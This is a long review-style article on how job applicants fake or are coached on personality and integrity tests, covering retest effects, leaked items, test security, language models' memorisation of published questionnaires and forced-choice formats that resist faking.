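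König and Jansen cite two other experiments that used different kinds of coaching. Miller and Barrett (2008) gave people a standard training session for personality tests used in police selection, and Sliter and Christiansen (2012) had people coach themselves with a book on beating personality tests. Both found effects on conscientiousness scores about as large as those in the table, so an applicant may not need a professional coach to benefit.

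The evidence on integrity tests, which employers use to screen for theft and other misconduct, is more mixed. An overt integrity test asks directly about dishonesty, while a covert one infers honesty from ordinary personality items. In *The Susceptibility of Overt and Covert Integrity Tests to Coaching and Faking*, Alliger, Lilienfeld and Mitchell (1996) told some participants simply to take both tests, told others to fake good, and coached others on the overt test, the covert test or both. The coaching consisted of simple rules for answering and advice on how to avoid triggering the scales that detect faking.

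On the overt test, coaching raised scores far more than the instruction to fake did. This is surprising, because it isn't hard to tell which answer to a question about stealing sounds honest. Participants who were only told to fake may have admitted to small lapses to seem believable, and a simple rule from a coach would remove that hesitation. On the covert test, neither faking nor coaching seemed to work, presumably because the wording of the items didn't reveal how they were scored and the coaching rules were too simple to make up for that.

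A later experiment that extended this work did not find the same advantage, as coached participants scored no better on integrity tests than participants simply told to fake good. But the coached participants largely avoided claiming unlikely virtues, so they looked less like fakers. The size of the score gain therefore seems to depend on the test and the coaching, while coached participants more consistently score low on scales meant to catch fakers.

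### Chatbots as coaches

Anyone with an internet connection can ask a chatbot to explain reverse-coding or suggest an answer to each item. Lievens and Dunlop, in *Effects of Applicants' Use of Generative AI in Personnel Selection*, treat chatbots as coaches for tests that applicants take unsupervised. Drawing on research into test coaching, they describe three scenarios for how chatbot use affects average scores and how well scores predict performance, and argue that some of the effects could be good for employers. For instance, an applicant might answer more accurately after a chatbot explains an ambiguous item, while a chatbot that supplies the best answer would only make the applicant look better.

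Applicants' scores have barely changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Testing After ChatGPT* (Dabdoub and Pool, 2026) compared large samples of real applicants from before and after the release on two cognitive tests and one personality test. The changes were statistically significant, as tiny differences often are in large samples, but they were close to zero and inconsistent in direction. Chatbots can get desirable scores on such tests, so the result suggests that few applicants were using them in a way that changed their scores much.

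Surveys of applicants support this, at least for 2024. Robie, Wingate and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments*, asked 5,675 applicants about their use of generative AI on a hiring test with cognitive and non-cognitive parts. Fewer than 3% said they had used it on its own, though up to 19% reported using it in combination with resources such as search engines. If each user gained 0.76 standard deviations, the average would rise by only 0.02 with 3% of applicants using it, too little to notice, and by 0.14 with 19%, which a large study should detect. An average that looks flat is therefore compatible with a few applicants gaining a lot.

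Neither study establishes how using a chatbot affects applicants' results. Robie, Wingate and colleagues found no systematic relation between using generative AI and scoring well on job fit, but weaker or more anxious applicants may be more likely to seek help, which could hide a benefit. Applicants also have reason to deny using it. A second survey of 3,356 applicants in 2025 found that reported use had increased, so the older figures are a poor guide to how common it is now. An experiment like the one with the two paragraphs, in which researchers randomly assign some applicants a chatbot, would give a clearer answer.

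### How much language models know about the tests

A language model may not need a coach if it already knows the tests. Han and colleagues, whose study of 21 models was discussed earlier, tested this knowledge in five ways. They used the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) and questionnaires on values (PVQ-40), moral judgment (MFQ) and three "dark" traits such as narcissism (SD-3).

Two tests checked how well the model knew the items' wording. In the first, the recall test mentioned earlier, the model had to reproduce an item given only the questionnaire's name and the item's number. Software converted the original item and the model's version into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and computed how similar the lists were, with 1 as a perfect match. In the second, the researchers removed the most informative word from an item, such as "reserved" from "I see myself as someone who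 is reserved", and the model had to supply it.

The other three tests concerned scoring. Two of them, matching items to traits and reaching a target score, were mentioned earlier. In the third, the model had to say how many points each answer to an item earns. The table compares the average of the 21 models and the results for GPT-5 with what a model without special knowledge might achieve.

| Test | Average model | GPT-5 | Baseline |
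|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing an item from its number (similarity) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32, for a plain definition of the trait |
| Supplying the missing key word (share correct) | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.16 to 0.41, for low-scoring models on each questionnaire |
| Matching items to traits (accuracy, 0 to 1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20, for guessing among five traits |
| Giving the points for each answer (average error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60, for random points on a five-point scale |
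| Choosing an answer to reach a target score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73, for random answers on a five-point scale |

The average model could thus identify what the items measure but showed almost no sign of having memorized which item was which. The baseline for missing words is weaker than the others because Han and colleagues took it from the lower-scoring models among their own 21. They assumed that low scorers had seen less of the tests, but those models may have seen them too.

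GPT-5 clearly remembered the BFI-44. Its versions of the items scored 0.67 for similarity, compared with 0.32 for the trait definitions. A second model graded how well the meanings matched and gave GPT-5's versions 5.7 out of 6 and GPT-4.1's 1.9. Nobody can work out a questionnaire's seventeenth item from its name, so GPT-5 must have seen the items in order or something very close to them. On the moral questionnaire, however, its similarity score was 0.31, no better than the baseline of 0.30.

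Some of the recall scores are based on very few answers, because models often refused to reproduce items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears to have recalled the moral questionnaire almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.95, but it refused 97% of the requests, which leaves about three answers. On the BFI-44 it refused 71% and its remaining answers got a grade of 4.6 out of 6, so it probably remembers at least some of the items. A refusal doesn't show that a model doesn't know the test, because it may reflect caution about copyrighted text.

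The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same developer, so current models may well have memorized more than these two had. There was little room to improve on trait matching and scoring, where GPT-5 was already close to perfect.

### Memory or inference

Han and colleagues interpret high scores on all these tests as signs of contamination, meaning that the models' training data included the test material. But high scores on trait matching and scoring don't necessarily show this, because people new to the test could also guess what many of the items measure. Random guessing is therefore too low a baseline, and the performance of such people would be a better one.

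Inference explains several results at least as well as memory does. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, reproduced BFI-44 items less accurately than a trait definition would (0.28 compared with 0.32) and supplied only 21% of the missing words. Yet it matched 98% of the items to the right trait, correctly gave the points for every answer and missed target scores by an average of 0.03. The simpler explanation seems to be that it worked out the scoring rules from the items in front of it, though it may have seen the questionnaire and retained the rules but not the wording.

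The prompts also supplied part of the key. Han and colleagues named the trait when they asked models to reach a target score, and reminded them to apply reverse-coding if necessary. This puts the models in roughly the position of König and Jansen's informed group, who had learned how the scoring works and only had to apply it. The test shows that models can use a key, but not that they would think of it unprompted.

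A model can also be good at giving the points for each answer but bad at reaching target scores, or the reverse. GPT-4o gave the points almost perfectly, with an average error of 0.10, but missed target scores by 0.77. Qwen3-235B, a larger relative of Qwen3-14B, had an error of 1.06 on the points but only 0.12 on target scores. Llama 3.1 405B gave points for BFI-44 answers with an average error of 2.25, which is worse than random. Writing every key backwards (5, 4, 3, 2, 1 instead of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5) would produce an error of 2.4, so this model was probably reversing most items instead of guessing. Yet it did far better than chance at reaching target scores on the same questionnaire. Some of the differences between models may therefore come from how they handled the instructions and be weak evidence of what they had seen in training.

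If exposure explained trait matching, models should do worse on less familiar questionnaires. As a rough measure of familiarity, Han and colleagues counted citations of a main paper on each questionnaire: about 12,600 for the BFI, 7,100 for the PVQ, 4,200 for the MFQ and 3,400 for the SD-3. Trait matching was 0.96 for the BFI, 0.91 for the PVQ, 0.95 for the MFQ and 0.93 for the SD-3, which hardly follows the order of citations. The PVQ is harder because it has ten values to choose from, and four questionnaires are too few for a firm conclusion. Still, one would expect this pattern if the models were relying mostly on the wording of the items.

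### How well people identify what a test measures

Psychologists have studied the same kind of inference in job candidates as the "ability to identify criteria", meaning how well a person can tell what a selection procedure is assessing. *Responding to personality tests in a selection context* (Klehe, Kleinmann and colleagues, 2012) reports that candidates usually identify only about a third to half of the requirements in assessment centers, structured interviews and integrity tests. In the paper's own study, 149 graduates and students went through a simulated two-day selection for a management trainee post. After each work exercise, they wrote down what they thought the observers had been assessing. They later matched these guesses to a list of qualities that included the three the observers had rated (planning, leadership and cooperation).

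Buehl, Melchers and colleagues (2018) had the same people answer interview questions once honestly and once as applicants. Those with higher cognitive ability improved their scores more, as did those who were better at identifying what the interview was meant to measure. Information can make up for a lack of this insight. In an experiment described by Klehe and colleagues, Kroger and Turnbull (1975) asked people to answer a personality test as someone in a particular social role would. Participants could do this for a familiar role, but managed an ambiguous one only after the researchers told them more about it. Coaching may help in a similar way, by telling people what uncoached people have to infer.

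The gap between the third to half that candidates identify and the models' 0.94 does not show that the models had seen the tests, because the two tasks are too different. Candidates had to produce their own guesses about an exercise that might have measured almost anything, whereas the models picked one trait from a short list for a single sentence. The sentences are also often easy to interpret. California POST's *NEO PI R*, guidance from the state's police standards commission on a well-known Big Five questionnaire, describes the questionnaire's items as transparent, like those of most such inventories. People who are new to the BFI-44 might do nearly as well as the models if they had the same list of five traits, and it would be easy to test this by giving them the task.

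A more direct test would use items that cannot have been in the training data. Researchers could write new statements for each trait, keep them offline and compare how well a model scores them with how well it scores published items. Inference is enough to explain the model's performance if it does equally well on both, but memory is contributing if it does much better on the published items.

Covert integrity tests use items whose scoring is hard to guess from their wording, so they could help check whether a language model has seen the scoring key. A model that reproduced the key much more accurately than intelligent people new to the test would probably have seen it. The same accuracy on transparent items would not be evidence of exposure, because their scoring can be guessed.

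König and Jansen's experiment would also be easy to repeat with models. Researchers could prompt a model to respond as a job applicant and add the two paragraphs about scoring to half of the prompts. If the model already uses the scoring key, the paragraphs should make no difference. If its scores rise, it was not applying the key unprompted, even though it could reproduce the key when prompted.

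Which remedy can work depends on whether the knowledge comes from memory or inference. New or secret items would stop a model that relies on having seen the old ones, or an applicant with a leaked answer key. They would do little against a model or applicant who can read "Make a mess of things" for the first time and tell which answer earns the points.

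## Retesting, leaked items and test security

Anyone who has taken a test has seen its items, even without a coach or a leaked answer key. Employers often let rejected applicants try again after some months, sometimes with the same questionnaire. The change in score between the two attempts is called the retest effect. It can come from better knowledge of the test or from a decision to answer differently, but a large part of it can be chance.

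### Applicants who failed and came back

Hausknecht (2010), in *Candidate Persistence and Personality Test Practice Effects*, followed 15,338 applicants for supervisory jobs at American hotels and casinos. Personality scores made up 65% of the overall result and two reasoning tests the other 35%. Of the 3,161 people who failed, 301 took the tests again. So did 56 of the 12,177 who passed, for example because their results had expired or they were applying for a different position. The company normally required applicants to wait six months before retesting, and the median gap was ten months.

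Everyone took the same form of the Gordon Personal Profile and Inventory both times. For each group of four phrases, candidates mark the one most like them and the one least like them. The scores are partly ipsative because choosing one phrase means passing over another, but the total is not fixed, so a candidate can still improve on several scales at once.

Candidates who had failed gained an average of 0.23 standard deviations across the eight scales, and candidates who had passed lost 0.02. But only four of the scales counted toward the result. The table compares the average scores of the 301 failed candidates with those of all 15,338 applicants, which are recalculated from the published group means.

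| Scale | Weight in the result | First attempt | Second attempt | Change (*d*) | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascendancy | 15% | 22.37 | 24.64 | 0.64 | 24.62 |
| Original thinking | 10% | 26.62 | 28.37 | 0.46 | 29.33 |
| Vigor | 20% | 28.32 | 29.73 | 0.37 | 30.46 |
| Personal relations | 20% | 26.82 | 28.11 | 0.29 | 29.16 |
| Sociability | none | 21.68 | 23.54 | 0.48 | 23.00 |
| Responsibility | none | 28.92 | 28.72 | −0.04 | 30.19 |
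| Emotional stability | none | 26.27 | 25.86 | −0.10 | 26.89 |
| Cautiousness | none | 26.40 | 25.20 | −0.27 | 25.95 |

The average gain was 0.44 on the scales that counted and 0.02 on the others. Candidates may have learned what the employer wanted, but they had failed largely because they scored low on the scales that counted, and low scores tend to rise on a second attempt even without learning.

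### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean raises the second scores of applicants rejected for low first scores, just as it can lower those of applicants hired for high ones. A group selected for low scores includes unusually many people who had bad luck, such as misreading a phrase. Their luck is ordinary on the second attempt, so the group's average moves back toward everyone else's.

The size of the effect depends on the correlation *r* between the two attempts. If scores are equally spread out both times, someone who starts *z* standard deviations from the group's average can expect a change of

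change = *g* − (1 − *r*)*z*

where *g* is the group's average gain. The lower the correlation, the further extreme scores move back.

Hausknecht estimated how much failed candidates' scores would change if they started one standard deviation below or above the group's average on a scale. Low scorers gained 0.98 standard deviations and high scorers lost 0.42. Putting these numbers into the formula gives two equations:

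*g* + (1 − *r*) = 0.98

*g* − (1 − *r*) = −0.42

The two estimates average to a gain of 0.28, which differs slightly from 0.23 because they adjust for other variables and use only the 265 candidates with complete data. Half the difference between them is 0.70, the amount by which low and high scorers each shift toward the middle. The failed candidates' retest correlation averaged 0.35, which alone predicts a shift of 0.65. The low correlation therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference in score change between low and high scorers.

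Hausknecht acknowledges that regression to the mean explains some of this, but takes the fact that low scorers gained more than high scorers lost as a sign that candidates worked on their weak scales. That doesn't follow, because the formula shows that a uniform gain of 0.28 would produce the same asymmetry.

Faking may partly explain the low correlation, because candidates who change their answers in different ways also change rank. For candidates who had passed, the correlation averaged 0.50, even though they had waited longer on average (20.6 months versus 11.8). This suggests that failing led people to answer differently. But with only 56 people in that group, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the difference is weak evidence.

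Regression to the mean can also explain part of the failed group's average gain. On the four scales that counted, the group started a total of 9.4 points below the average applicant and gained 6.7 points. If the correlation between attempts were 0.50 among applicants in general, about half of the shortfall, or 4.7 points, should disappear by chance, which is 70% of the gain. With a correlation of 0.70, the share would be about 40%.

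Comparing failed candidates with those who passed does not solve this problem. Nearly four in five applicants passed, and the 56 who came back had started within a point of the average applicant on every scale. Regression to the mean would have changed their scores very little, so their stable scores are not evidence that they answered more honestly.

Chance doesn't explain all of the changes, because it should move a group closer to the average of all applicants but not past it. The failed candidates went from below average to above average on sociability, and from above average to below average on cautiousness. Responsibility and emotional stability, already below average, fell slightly further, though not by a statistically significant amount. The candidates seem to have chosen bolder phrases over careful ones, which is a plausible reaction to being turned down for a job as a supervisor.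 Some of the retest effect is therefore probably deliberate, but that part is smaller than the raw gain of 0.44.

### Why studies of retesting disagree

*Personality measurement, faking, and employment selection* (Hogan, Barrett and Hogan, 2007) found almost no retest effect among 5,266 rejected applicants who reapplied for the same job six months later and completed the same questionnaire. No more than 5.2% improved on any one scale, and scores were as likely to fall as to rise. The researchers concluded that faking is not a significant problem in real selection. Hogan Assessments' *How to Defend Personality Measurement* cites the result to make the same argument, but the company sells personality tests and so has a commercial interest in the question.

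Counting how many people improved is not a sensitive test, because a person's score has to rise a lot before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If scores on the two attempts correlate at 0.70, only a gain of more than 1.5 standard deviations counts as an improvement at the usual 95% threshold. Even if everyone's true gain were 0.3 standard deviations, the share of improvers would rise only from the 2.5% expected by chance to about 6%. The averages are more convincing. Hausknecht reports that the average gain in this study did not exceed 0.10 on any scale.

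Even so, stable scores don't show that applicants were honest. Both attempts were real job applications, so people who exaggerated equally both times would also have stable scores. The study is evidence against faking only if we expect rejection to make applicants exaggerate more.

Ellingson, Sackett and Connelly (2007), in *Personality assessment across selection and development contexts*, avoided this problem for part of their sample. They studied 713 people who had completed the California Psychological Inventory twice. Some had taken it once for a selection decision and once for their own professional development, when people have less reason to fake. Overall, they found only limited distortion. The largest gains, which Hausknecht reports as 0.26 on average, came from people who took the test for development first and for selection later.

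*Retesting After Initial Failure, Coaching Rumors, and Warnings Against Faking* (Landers, Sackett and Tuzinski, 2011) reports a much larger effect among 32,311 applicants for management jobs at an American retail chain, who took an online rating-scale test. Some answered every item with a 1 or a 5, which the researchers call blatant extreme responding. NeoAcademic's *Combatting Lying on Personality Tests with Interactive Warnings* (2012) puts their share at up to 6% of the applicants, or nearly 2,000 people. The pattern became more common over time among employees seeking promotion, but not among outsiders, so a rumor about how to beat the test had probably spread within the company.

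All-extreme answering was even more common among employees who failed the test and retook it, and their scores rose substantially. Hausknecht cites an earlier manuscript by the same researchers, in which 470 managers gained between 0.72 and 1.17 standard deviations, depending on the scale.

After a year, the retailer added an interactive warning that appeared if an applicant gave only extreme answers on the first page. NeoAcademic reports that the rate of all-extreme answering then dropped by about 2%, presumably percentage points. Landers and colleagues concluded that such warnings slow the spread of a coaching rumor. The warnings may also teach applicants to fake less obviously. Someone who gives the best answer to 40 of 50 items and the second-best to the other ten still averages 4.80 out of 5 but isn't counted as an all-extreme responder. The drop therefore doesn't measure how many applicants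 became more honest.

| Study | People retested | Average change (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Hogan and colleagues | Outside applicants for a customer service job, after rejection | At most 0.10 on any scale |
| Hausknecht | Candidates for supervisor, after failing | 0.23 |
| Ellingson and colleagues | Employees and applicants at various organizations, tested for development and then for selection | 0.26 |
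| Landers and colleagues (earlier manuscript) | Managers seeking promotion | 0.72 to 1.17, depending on the scale |

Hausknecht suggests that insiders change their answers more because they have more at stake, can ask colleagues for advice and sometimes receive detailed feedback. In the hotel and casino study, insiders' odds of retaking the test were also 4.55 times those of outsiders. The test format probably matters too, because the retailer's rating scale let applicants give the best answer to every item, whereas the hotel and casino company's forced-choice test did not.

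There is some direct evidence that feedback affects how applicants answer a retest. Holladay, David and Johnson (2013), in *Retesting personality in employee selection*, found that applicants who had learned they were rejected because of a low personality score changed their answers more than applicants without feedback or a comparison group of students with no incentive to fake. They were also more likely to use faking strategies the second time. But if their first scores were lower than those of the other groups, regression to the mean would also have raised their scores more.

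Hausknecht's own data give less support to the feedback explanation. Insiders received a three-page summary of their results, while outsiders learned only whether they had passed. On the retest, insiders who had failed did not score significantly higher than outsiders on any scale, after adjustment for first scores. The only clear difference was that insiders scored 2.1 points lower on cautiousness. The margin of error is around 1.2 points per scale, so the summary could have helped a little. Still, outsiders may have guessed from the rejection alone that they should answer more boldly.

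### What a leaked item gives away

A rumor like the one at the retailer spreads a strategy, but applicants can also pass on the questions themselves. *Test Coaching on Assessments of Cognitive Constructs* (Do, 2010) calls this item sharing and describes three steps: one person memorizes items during a test, a second person learns them before taking it, and the second person then uses that knowledge to answer. A supervisor in the room can stop people from copying answers but cannot see that someone already knows the questions.

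Employers' tests are especially vulnerable to leaks. Applicants don't pay to take them, so no fees cover the cost of writing new items, and many employers use one form or a few for a long time. Hiring often continues all year, so early applicants have plenty of time to talk to later ones. In Do's experiment, even casual sharing raised reasoning test scores by small to moderate amounts.

A leak does more damage to an ability test than to most personality tests. Glaze (2009) points out in *The Magnitude and Extent of Malfeasance on Unproctored Internet–Based Tests* that ability items, unlike personality items, have correct answers. The failed candidates in Hausknecht's study averaged 11.4 out of 30 on their first attempt at the abstract reasoning test. Learning the answers to ten randomly chosen items beforehand would raise such a candidate's expected score by 6.2 points, or about 1.1 standard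 deviations. The candidate would then score almost as high as the average person who passed, with no improvement in reasoning ability.

The same candidate would learn much less from ten leaked conscientiousness items. Most applicants can already tell that they should agree with "Like order", as the high conscientiousness scores of König and Jansen's uninformed group suggest. Seeing the items in advance mainly gives applicants time to think. They would gain more from knowing which traits the employer counts and whether a very high score is desirable. At the hotel and casino company, the useful information would have been that ascendancy counted and cautiousness did not. The scoring key itself would be worth having for items whose scoring is hard to guess, such as those in covert integrity tests.

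Many employers let applicants take tests online without supervision, which is known as unproctored testing. An applicant can then look up answers, photograph the questions or have someone else take the test. Glaze lists countermeasures including webcams, analysis of typing patterns, software that blocks other websites and a supervised retest for promising candidates. A strict time limit also helps by leaving less time to look up answers.

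These measures are mainly useful for ability tests, because a supervisor can't see whether a personality answer is honest. Glaze compared people's scores on unsupervised online tests with their scores when they retook the tests as research participants. The shifts in personality scores were similar to those found in supervised testing, so the lack of supervision did not seem to encourage more faking. The changes in ability scores looked more like practice effects than cheating, though the test's tight time limit may have prevented cheating that a slower test would have allowed.

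### Waiting periods, parallel forms and item banks

Employers commonly make applicants wait before retaking a test, hoping they will forget the items. For personality tests, there is little evidence that a longer wait reduces the retest effect. In Hausknecht's study, the gaps ranged from 2 to 40 months, and their length had no significant effect on second scores for any scale. Hausknecht reports that Ellingson and colleagues also found no relation, with gaps of up to seven years. This may be because applicants probably still remember being rejected, even if they have forgotten the wording of the items.

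Talogy's *Caliper Re-Testing Guidelines* recommend waiting at least five years before retaking the Caliper Profile, partly because personality changes slowly. A waiting period also limits how many chances an applicant has to pass by luck. If an applicant has a 20% chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once in a year is 36% with two attempts and 93% with twelve. Real attempts are not independent, so the difference would be smaller, but frequent retesting would still let more people pass by chance.

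A parallel form measures the same traits with different items, so remembering or leaking the old items no longer helps. But applicants can still use what they have learned about the employer's preferences. For candidates who have received detailed feedback, Hausknecht suggests switching to another kind of assessment, such as a structured interview. An interviewer can ask for examples, which a new set of rating scales does not allow.

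Large item banks work on a similar principle. ERE's *Cheating on Employment Tests*, an article for recruiters, lists them among the defenses against reconstructed answer keys, along with parallel forms and computer adaptive tests, which choose each item based on earlier answers. Suppose a test draws 50 items at random from a bank of 500. If one applicant remembers all 50 and passes them on, the next applicant will recognize about five. If ten applicants pool what they remember, they will have about 65% of the bank, and the next applicant will recognize about 32 items.

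Pooling of this kind is common enough to compromise real item banks. Do cites a 2004 study of websites where people post questions from computer certification exams. The posted questions were surprisingly accurate, and most of the item bank was available after about eight months. Adaptive tests also tend to choose the most informative items, so those items leak first. Exposure control limits how often the software may use each item, but it makes the test somewhat less precise.

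None of these measures can protect public-domain questionnaires such as those of the IPIP. Publication lets researchers use the items freely and check each other's work. This works well for research in which nobody gains from a high score, but less well for hiring, where applicants do.

Professional bodies have published guidance on these problems. *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (fifth edition, 2018), from the US-based Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, covers employment testing in general. The International Test Commission's *International Guidelines on the Security of Tests, Examinations, and Other Assessments* (2014) cover security, and its *Guidelines for Technology-Based Assessment* (2022), written with the Association of Test Publishers, cover digital testing. All three appeared no later than 2022, the year ChatGPT was released,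 so testing language models was probably not their main concern.

### Retesting a language model

A language model normally keeps nothing from one session to the next, because its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, do not change while people use it. If a researcher gives it the same questionnaire in a new session, it has no memory of the items or of an earlier rejection. Its scores should differ only by chance, unless the developer has changed the model in the meantime. Some chatbots save notes about earlier conversations, so researchers need to turn this feature off or start with a new account.

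Regression to the mean still occurs, because answers vary from run to run. GPT-5's conscientiousness score had a standard deviation of 0.16 across the 20 runs by Sakai and colleagues. With that much variation, if a company tests 20 prompts meant to make its chatbot more conscientious, once each, and none has any effect, the best prompt will score about 0.30 points above the true average by luck. The advantage will disappear on a second test. The company can avoid most of this error by running the questionnaire many times for each prompt, which is impossible with a human applicant.

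Researchers can also simulate a retest by putting the model's earlier answers into the prompt and adding that the application failed. To study feedback, they could mention only the rejection in some prompts and also say which trait was too low in others. A third set should contain the earlier answers without any outcome, because a model may simply continue in the same style. If scores on the named trait rose only when the prompt gave the reason, the model's behavior would resemble that of the applicants studied by Holladay and colleagues, though this would not show that the model wanted the job.

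The next model from the same developer is the closest counterpart to an applicant who returns with more knowledge. Researchers publish questionnaires, scoring keys, models' answers and papers explaining why the answers look suspicious, all of which can end up in the training data of later models. The rumor at the retailer reached employees but not outsiders, whereas a published paper can reach models from every developer that collects text from the web. Each copy of a model trained on that paper starts with the same exposure.

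People forget test items over time, so waiting before a retest makes the items less familiar to them. Waiting has the opposite effect in language models because the amount of published material about a test usually grows. A questionnaire that was new to one model may be familiar to its successor a few months later.

A higher score in the successor would not prove contamination, since developers change much else between versions. Researchers could separate the explanations by giving both models the published questionnaire and a new parallel form that neither has seen. Suppose that conscientiousness rises from 3.6 in the older model to 4.3 in the newer one on the published form, and from 3.6 to 4.1 on the new form. Other changes explain the 0.5-point rise on the new form, and greater exposure could explain the additional 0.2 points on the published form. This method requires continued access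 to the older model, which is easiest if its developer has released the parameters for download.

### Keeping items out of training data

Withholding the items is the most direct protection. A research group can write a questionnaire, keep it offline and publish only the results. But other researchers then can't repeat the test or check whether the items were sensible. This is a serious drawback because small changes in a prompt can change a model's scores. Publishing a few sample items and letting other groups examine the rest under a confidentiality agreement would only partly solve this problem.

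Most of the strongest models run on their developers' computers, so a researcher who tests one sends every item to the company, including withheld ones. Whether the company stores the text or trains on it depends on the product, the settings and the contract. A stored prompt contains the exact wording of every item, whereas an applicant who leaks a test usually remembers only parts of it.

Researchers can limit leaks by using a service that excludes prompts from training and by scoring the answers on their own computers, without sharing the scoring key. Keeping the key private helps little with items whose scoring is obvious, but it would protect a covert test. Researchers can avoid the problem altogether by running a model with downloadable parameters on a computer without an internet connection.

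Researchers need to take the same precautions during the test. A model that can search the web, like an unsupervised applicant with a browser, could look up a published key even if its training data did not contain one. Researchers should turn off search, or at least record what the model looked up. They should also note the exact model version, because a provider may put a different model behind the same product name, much as an applicant might send a friend to take the test.

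Some creators of AI tests add a marker to their files, often called a canary string, which is a long random code with a request that developers leave any document containing it out of the training data. The code also helps to detect leaks. If a model can complete it from the first few characters, the model was almost certainly trained on a document that contained it. Failure to complete the code proves little, since models don't memorize everything they train on.

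Markers work only if developers cooperate and every copy keeps the code. Someone who pastes ten items into a forum post or prints them in a paper's appendix will probably leave it out. Markers also come too late for well-known questionnaires, which have circulated without them for decades. They are most useful for new tests whose authors want to share the files with other researchers.

New test forms require less trust in developers. If researchers write items after a model's training has ended, that model can't have trained on them. This protection lasts only until the items become public, so each study should report when its items were written, when they were published, and when the model's training data ends. A large item bank could supply a new selection for every study, but if each study published its selection, later models could eventually train on most of the bank, as with the ten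 applicants who pooled their memories.

New items also need testing on people. Without human data, nobody can tell whether a model scores lower on the new form because it memorized the old one or because the new statements are harder to agree with. Almost anyone, for example, will give "Never leave a single thing out of place" a lower rating than "Like order". If the same people answer both forms, researchers can measure the difference between their scores and subtract it from the difference between the model's scores.

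Fresh forms might not change models' scores much, since paraphrasing the items made little difference in experiments by Salecha and colleagues. Paraphrases keep the meaning of the old items, though, so entirely new statements would be a stronger test. If a model's scores were just as favorable on those, researchers would have to change the question format instead.

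## How forced-choice questionnaires resist faking in people

In forced-choice questionnaires, respondents choose between statements instead of rating each one. Unlike secret or newly written items, this format can work even when applicants know what every statement measures. According to Martínez and Salgado, research on the format goes back to the 1940s, and most studies find that it reduces faking but does not eliminate it. How well it works depends mainly on which statements appear together and how the test turns choices into scores.

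### From ratings to choices

The simplest forced-choice question is a pair of statements, such as "Get chores done right away" and "Comfort people who are upset". Respondents pick the statement that describes them better. The chores statement counts toward conscientiousness and the comforting one toward agreeableness. An applicant could give both a 5 on a rating scale, but here has to choose between claiming to be prompt and claiming to be kind. The format also prevents acquiescence, because respondents can't agree with everything.

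Many questionnaires use larger blocks. An invented block of four might look like this:

- Get chores done right away (conscientiousness)
- Comfort people who are upset (agreeableness)
- Start conversations with strangers (extraversion)
- Stay calm under pressure (emotional stability)

Respondents usually mark the statement most like them and the one least like them, as on the Gordon questionnaire taken by the hotel and casino applicants in Hausknecht's study. Four statements make six pairs, and the two marks show which statement is more like the respondent in five of them. If a respondent marks staying calm as "most" and starting conversations as "least", only the order of chores and comforting is unknown. Ranking all four statements would show that order too.

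Applicants can easily fake a forced choice when one statement sounds better than the other, as with "Get chores done right away" and "Make a mess of things". Test developers therefore use desirability matching, in which people rate how good each statement sounds and statements with similar ratings go in the same block. Wetzel, Frick and Brown (2020), in *Does multidimensional forced-choice prevent faking?*, describe a questionnaire built from 213 statements that 33 psychology students had rated this way. In one block, even respondents who want to impress have to rank one of these statements first: "I am not interested in other people's problems", "I am a loner" or "I dislike myself".

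### Why an equal bonus cancels

Suppose an applicant feels that the chores statement fits her with a strength of 2.0 and the comforting statement with a strength of 2.6. If she answers honestly, she picks comforting. If she answers to get the job, each statement gets a bonus for how good it would sound to the employer. If both bonuses are 1.5, the strengths become 3.5 and 4.1. She would rate both statements higher on a rating scale, but in the pair she still picks comforting because the gap remains 0.6.

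If the job is in office administration, the chores statement might get a bonus of 2.5 while the comforting one still gets 1.5. The strengths are then 4.5 and 4.1, and she switches to chores. With *u* for how well a statement fits and *b* for its bonus, the comparison is

(*u*₁ + *b*₁) − (*u*₂ + *b*₂) = (*u*₁ − *u*₂) + (*b*₁ − *b*₂)

Only the difference between the bonuses affects the choice. A more eager applicant might double both bonuses. Equal bonuses would still cancel, but the advantage of the chores statement would grow from 1.0 to 2.0. Good matching therefore still works when the motive to fake is strong, but the damage from poor matching grows with the motive.

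This reasoning assumes that applicants still consider how well the statements fit them. An applicant who looks only for the better-sounding statement won't find one in a perfectly matched pair and may pick at random. Random picks won't push a group's average toward the desirable end, but they carry no information about the individual. A matched questionnaire could therefore keep average scores fairly steady while faking still changed how the candidates ranked.

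### Scores with a fixed total

The easiest way to score a forced-choice questionnaire is to give points for ranks. Suppose a test has ten blocks of three statements, one each for conscientiousness, agreeableness and extraversion. The statement ranked first earns its trait 2 points, the next 1 point and the last none. Every respondent then gets 30 points in total. The table shows two invented respondents who rank the traits in the same order in every block.

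| | Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Extraversion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's true level (0 to 10) | 9 | 8 | 7 | |
| Ben's true level (0 to 10) | 4 | 3 | 2 | |
| Ann's score | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Ben's score | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

Ann is well above Ben on every trait, yet their scores are identical. Such scores are ipsative, meaning they compare a trait with the same person's other traits. An employer can learn from them that conscientiousness is Ben's strongest trait, but not whether he is more conscientious than Ann, which is what the employer wants to know.

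A fixed total also distorts the correlations between traits, because points gained on one scale have to come from another. If *k* scales have equally spread scores and a fixed total, the average correlation between them must be −1/(*k* − 1). For the Big Five this is −0.25, even if the traits themselves are unrelated.

Many forced-choice questionnaires, including the Gordon one, are only partly ipsative, or quasi-ipsative, because their totals are not fixed. Scores that allow full comparison between people are called normative. Martínez and Salgado use "normative" more narrowly, for questionnaires whose blocks each measure a single trait, so different reviews may use the word for different kinds of test.

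### Recovering trait levels from choices

The Thurstonian item response model is a way of getting normative scores out of forced choices. It builds on the work of the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who treated a choice as a comparison between two impressions that vary somewhat from moment to moment. In the model, the appeal of a statement to a respondent, called its utility, is

*t* = *μ* + *λθ* + *ε*

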